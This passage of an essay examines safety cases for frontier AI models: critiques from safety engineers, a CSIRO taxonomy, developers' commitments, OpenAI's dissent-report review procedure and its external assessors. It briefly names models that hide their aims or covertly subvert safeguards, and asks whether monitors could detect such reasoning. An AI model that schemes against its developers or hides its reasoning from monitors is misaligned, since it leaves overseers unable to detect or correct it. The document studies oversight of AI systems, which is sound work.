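But a panel can agree and still be wrong. If ten experts are each typically out by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically out by about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when every expert is a copy of one model, the average is out by about 9 points, hardly better than a single expert. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case. They suggested using the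 estimates to decide which defeaters to investigate first. That is easier to defend than quoting a figure for C1, because a poor estimate would waste only some of the investigators' time.

### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, at York, argue that work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method. Both 2024 proposals justify safety cases partly by their use in industries such as nuclear power. This justification fails if developers do not adopt those industries' techniques.

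Their main complaint is that developers write most of these cases after the model exists, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that the tests confirm those decisions. They therefore think a frontier developer should also argue from its choices about training data, model design and organisation. They object in particular to a 2025 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, which in their reading treats arguments about an organisation's culture as relevant only to weaker systems. They think such arguments matter more as systems become more capable.

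They also find faults in the diagrams. Goemans's template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument between them. Users of CAE discourage this, and the argument matters here because no finite set of tests can establish "no risk" without some reason why the tests are enough. None of the papers on frontier safety cases that they list had been formally peer reviewed.

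This criticism can be partly answered. An engine designer understands why a thicker blade is stronger, but nobody can predict with similar confidence what a change in training data will do to a large model. Safety cases for such models must therefore rely more on tests, at least for now. Buhl and colleagues do discuss the whole lifecycle, though briefly, and Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decisions about training.

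Feakins and colleagues' own example also shows how hard the task is. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The arguments beneath it cover weapons of mass destruction and models that hide their aims, and are divided into development, deployment and the period afterwards. This structure is more complete than a set of final tests. But its evidence consists of published research, and a paper showing that a technique worked on one model is not evidence that it worked on another, so a developer would have to replace every item with evidence about its own model.

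Their proposal to use ALARP also works only if somebody first puts a finite value on the harm, and there is no agreed value for human extinction. They note that if a catastrophe could end humanity, its severity seems infinite and even a tiny probability becomes intolerable, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But if the loss is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability has an infinite benefit, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate. With a finite value, the test gives a limit. For a catastrophe that kills 5,000 people, at £2 million for each death prevented, a safeguard that cuts the probability by 1 in 1,000 is worth £10 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt it at any cost up to £100 million.

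Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued against the whole approach in 2025, saying that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and reporting the risk. His argument is close to Leveson's about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the criticism applies to cases written at the end.

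### Sorting the arguments

Lee and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO accept that AI needs different arguments and try to organise them in a taxonomy of three lists.

| Part of the case | Types |
|---|---|
| Claims | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Arguments | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, from operation, model-based |

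The categories overlap on purpose, so two people may classify the same argument differently. Lee and colleagues also provide templates and four reusable patterns, which cover discovering capabilities through testing, comparing risks without a known right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds.

Comparison is the most distinctive of these. Their case study is a government system that helps evaluate tenders. When nobody knows the correct ranking of the bids, the author can argue that the system does no worse than the officials it assists. This is reasonable if the officials' record is acceptable, but nobody may have checked it. Average performance can also hide a difference in how errors spread. If 20 departments each have their own panel, one panel's prejudice affects one department, but a flaw in a shared program affects all 20.

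A taxonomy helps a reviewer see what kind of support a claim has and ask for another kind, but it cannot show whether the support is good enough.

### What the developers have promised

Feakins and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, and before some large-scale use of such models inside the company.

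OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately describes how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for a report justifying why a model's risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case in substance.

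On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results its developers want. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this type of training, not deployment inside or outside the company.

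The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the review procedure for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

1. The team responsible for the training run writes the case.
2. Somebody else writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
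4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
5. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

The guidelines answer some of the old criticisms. The dissent report gives a named person the job of finding defeaters, and the fifth step allows for the case ceasing to be true. The guidelines also apply during training, which partly answers the complaint that developers argue for safety only at release. But the company wrote them for itself and was still putting them into practice. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, must produce an adequate case as a condition of its licence and cannot change what counts as adequate.

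By 18 November the wording had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. OpenAI now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. OpenAI also reported that it had paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. This shows that safety concerns can delay a product, but not that a safety case caused the delay.

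The procedure depends on employees who are willing to write an unwelcome dissent report. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but what employees believe about the dismissals will affect what they write.

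### Who reviews the cases from outside

The three leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, as do the authors. The Nimrod project team had a similar role, writing part of its safety case and accepting the whole. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

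| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within agreed access; a second assessment is not yet final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
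| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI describes these assessments as complementing its safety cases. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI promises the safety case documents only to Transluce, whose task is to examine the tests. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a safety case, that would mean checking that the training run matches its description, much as the pump's service records have to show that the wards use the limiter that the maker tested.

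Apollo's assignment comes closest to reviewing an argument, because it consists of four claims: training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, tests could not get them to do so, they have not tried to during internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If people could not detect such reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence that no model had tried. In a graph, the fourth claim would support the third, and a reviewer would start with the fourth.

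Several researchers found the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the reporters of Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Similar conversations with programmers revealed the hidden weakness in BlackBerry's case. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

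Anthropic has offered more access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, but excluded some categories of information, such as the design of its models. These exclusions protect trade secrets, but they also cover the part of development that Feakins and colleagues most want a safety case to include.

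None of these arrangements gives an outsider the power that HSE has over an oil platform. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They left open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A regulator relying on these figures would have to trust the company to say when a safety case was due.
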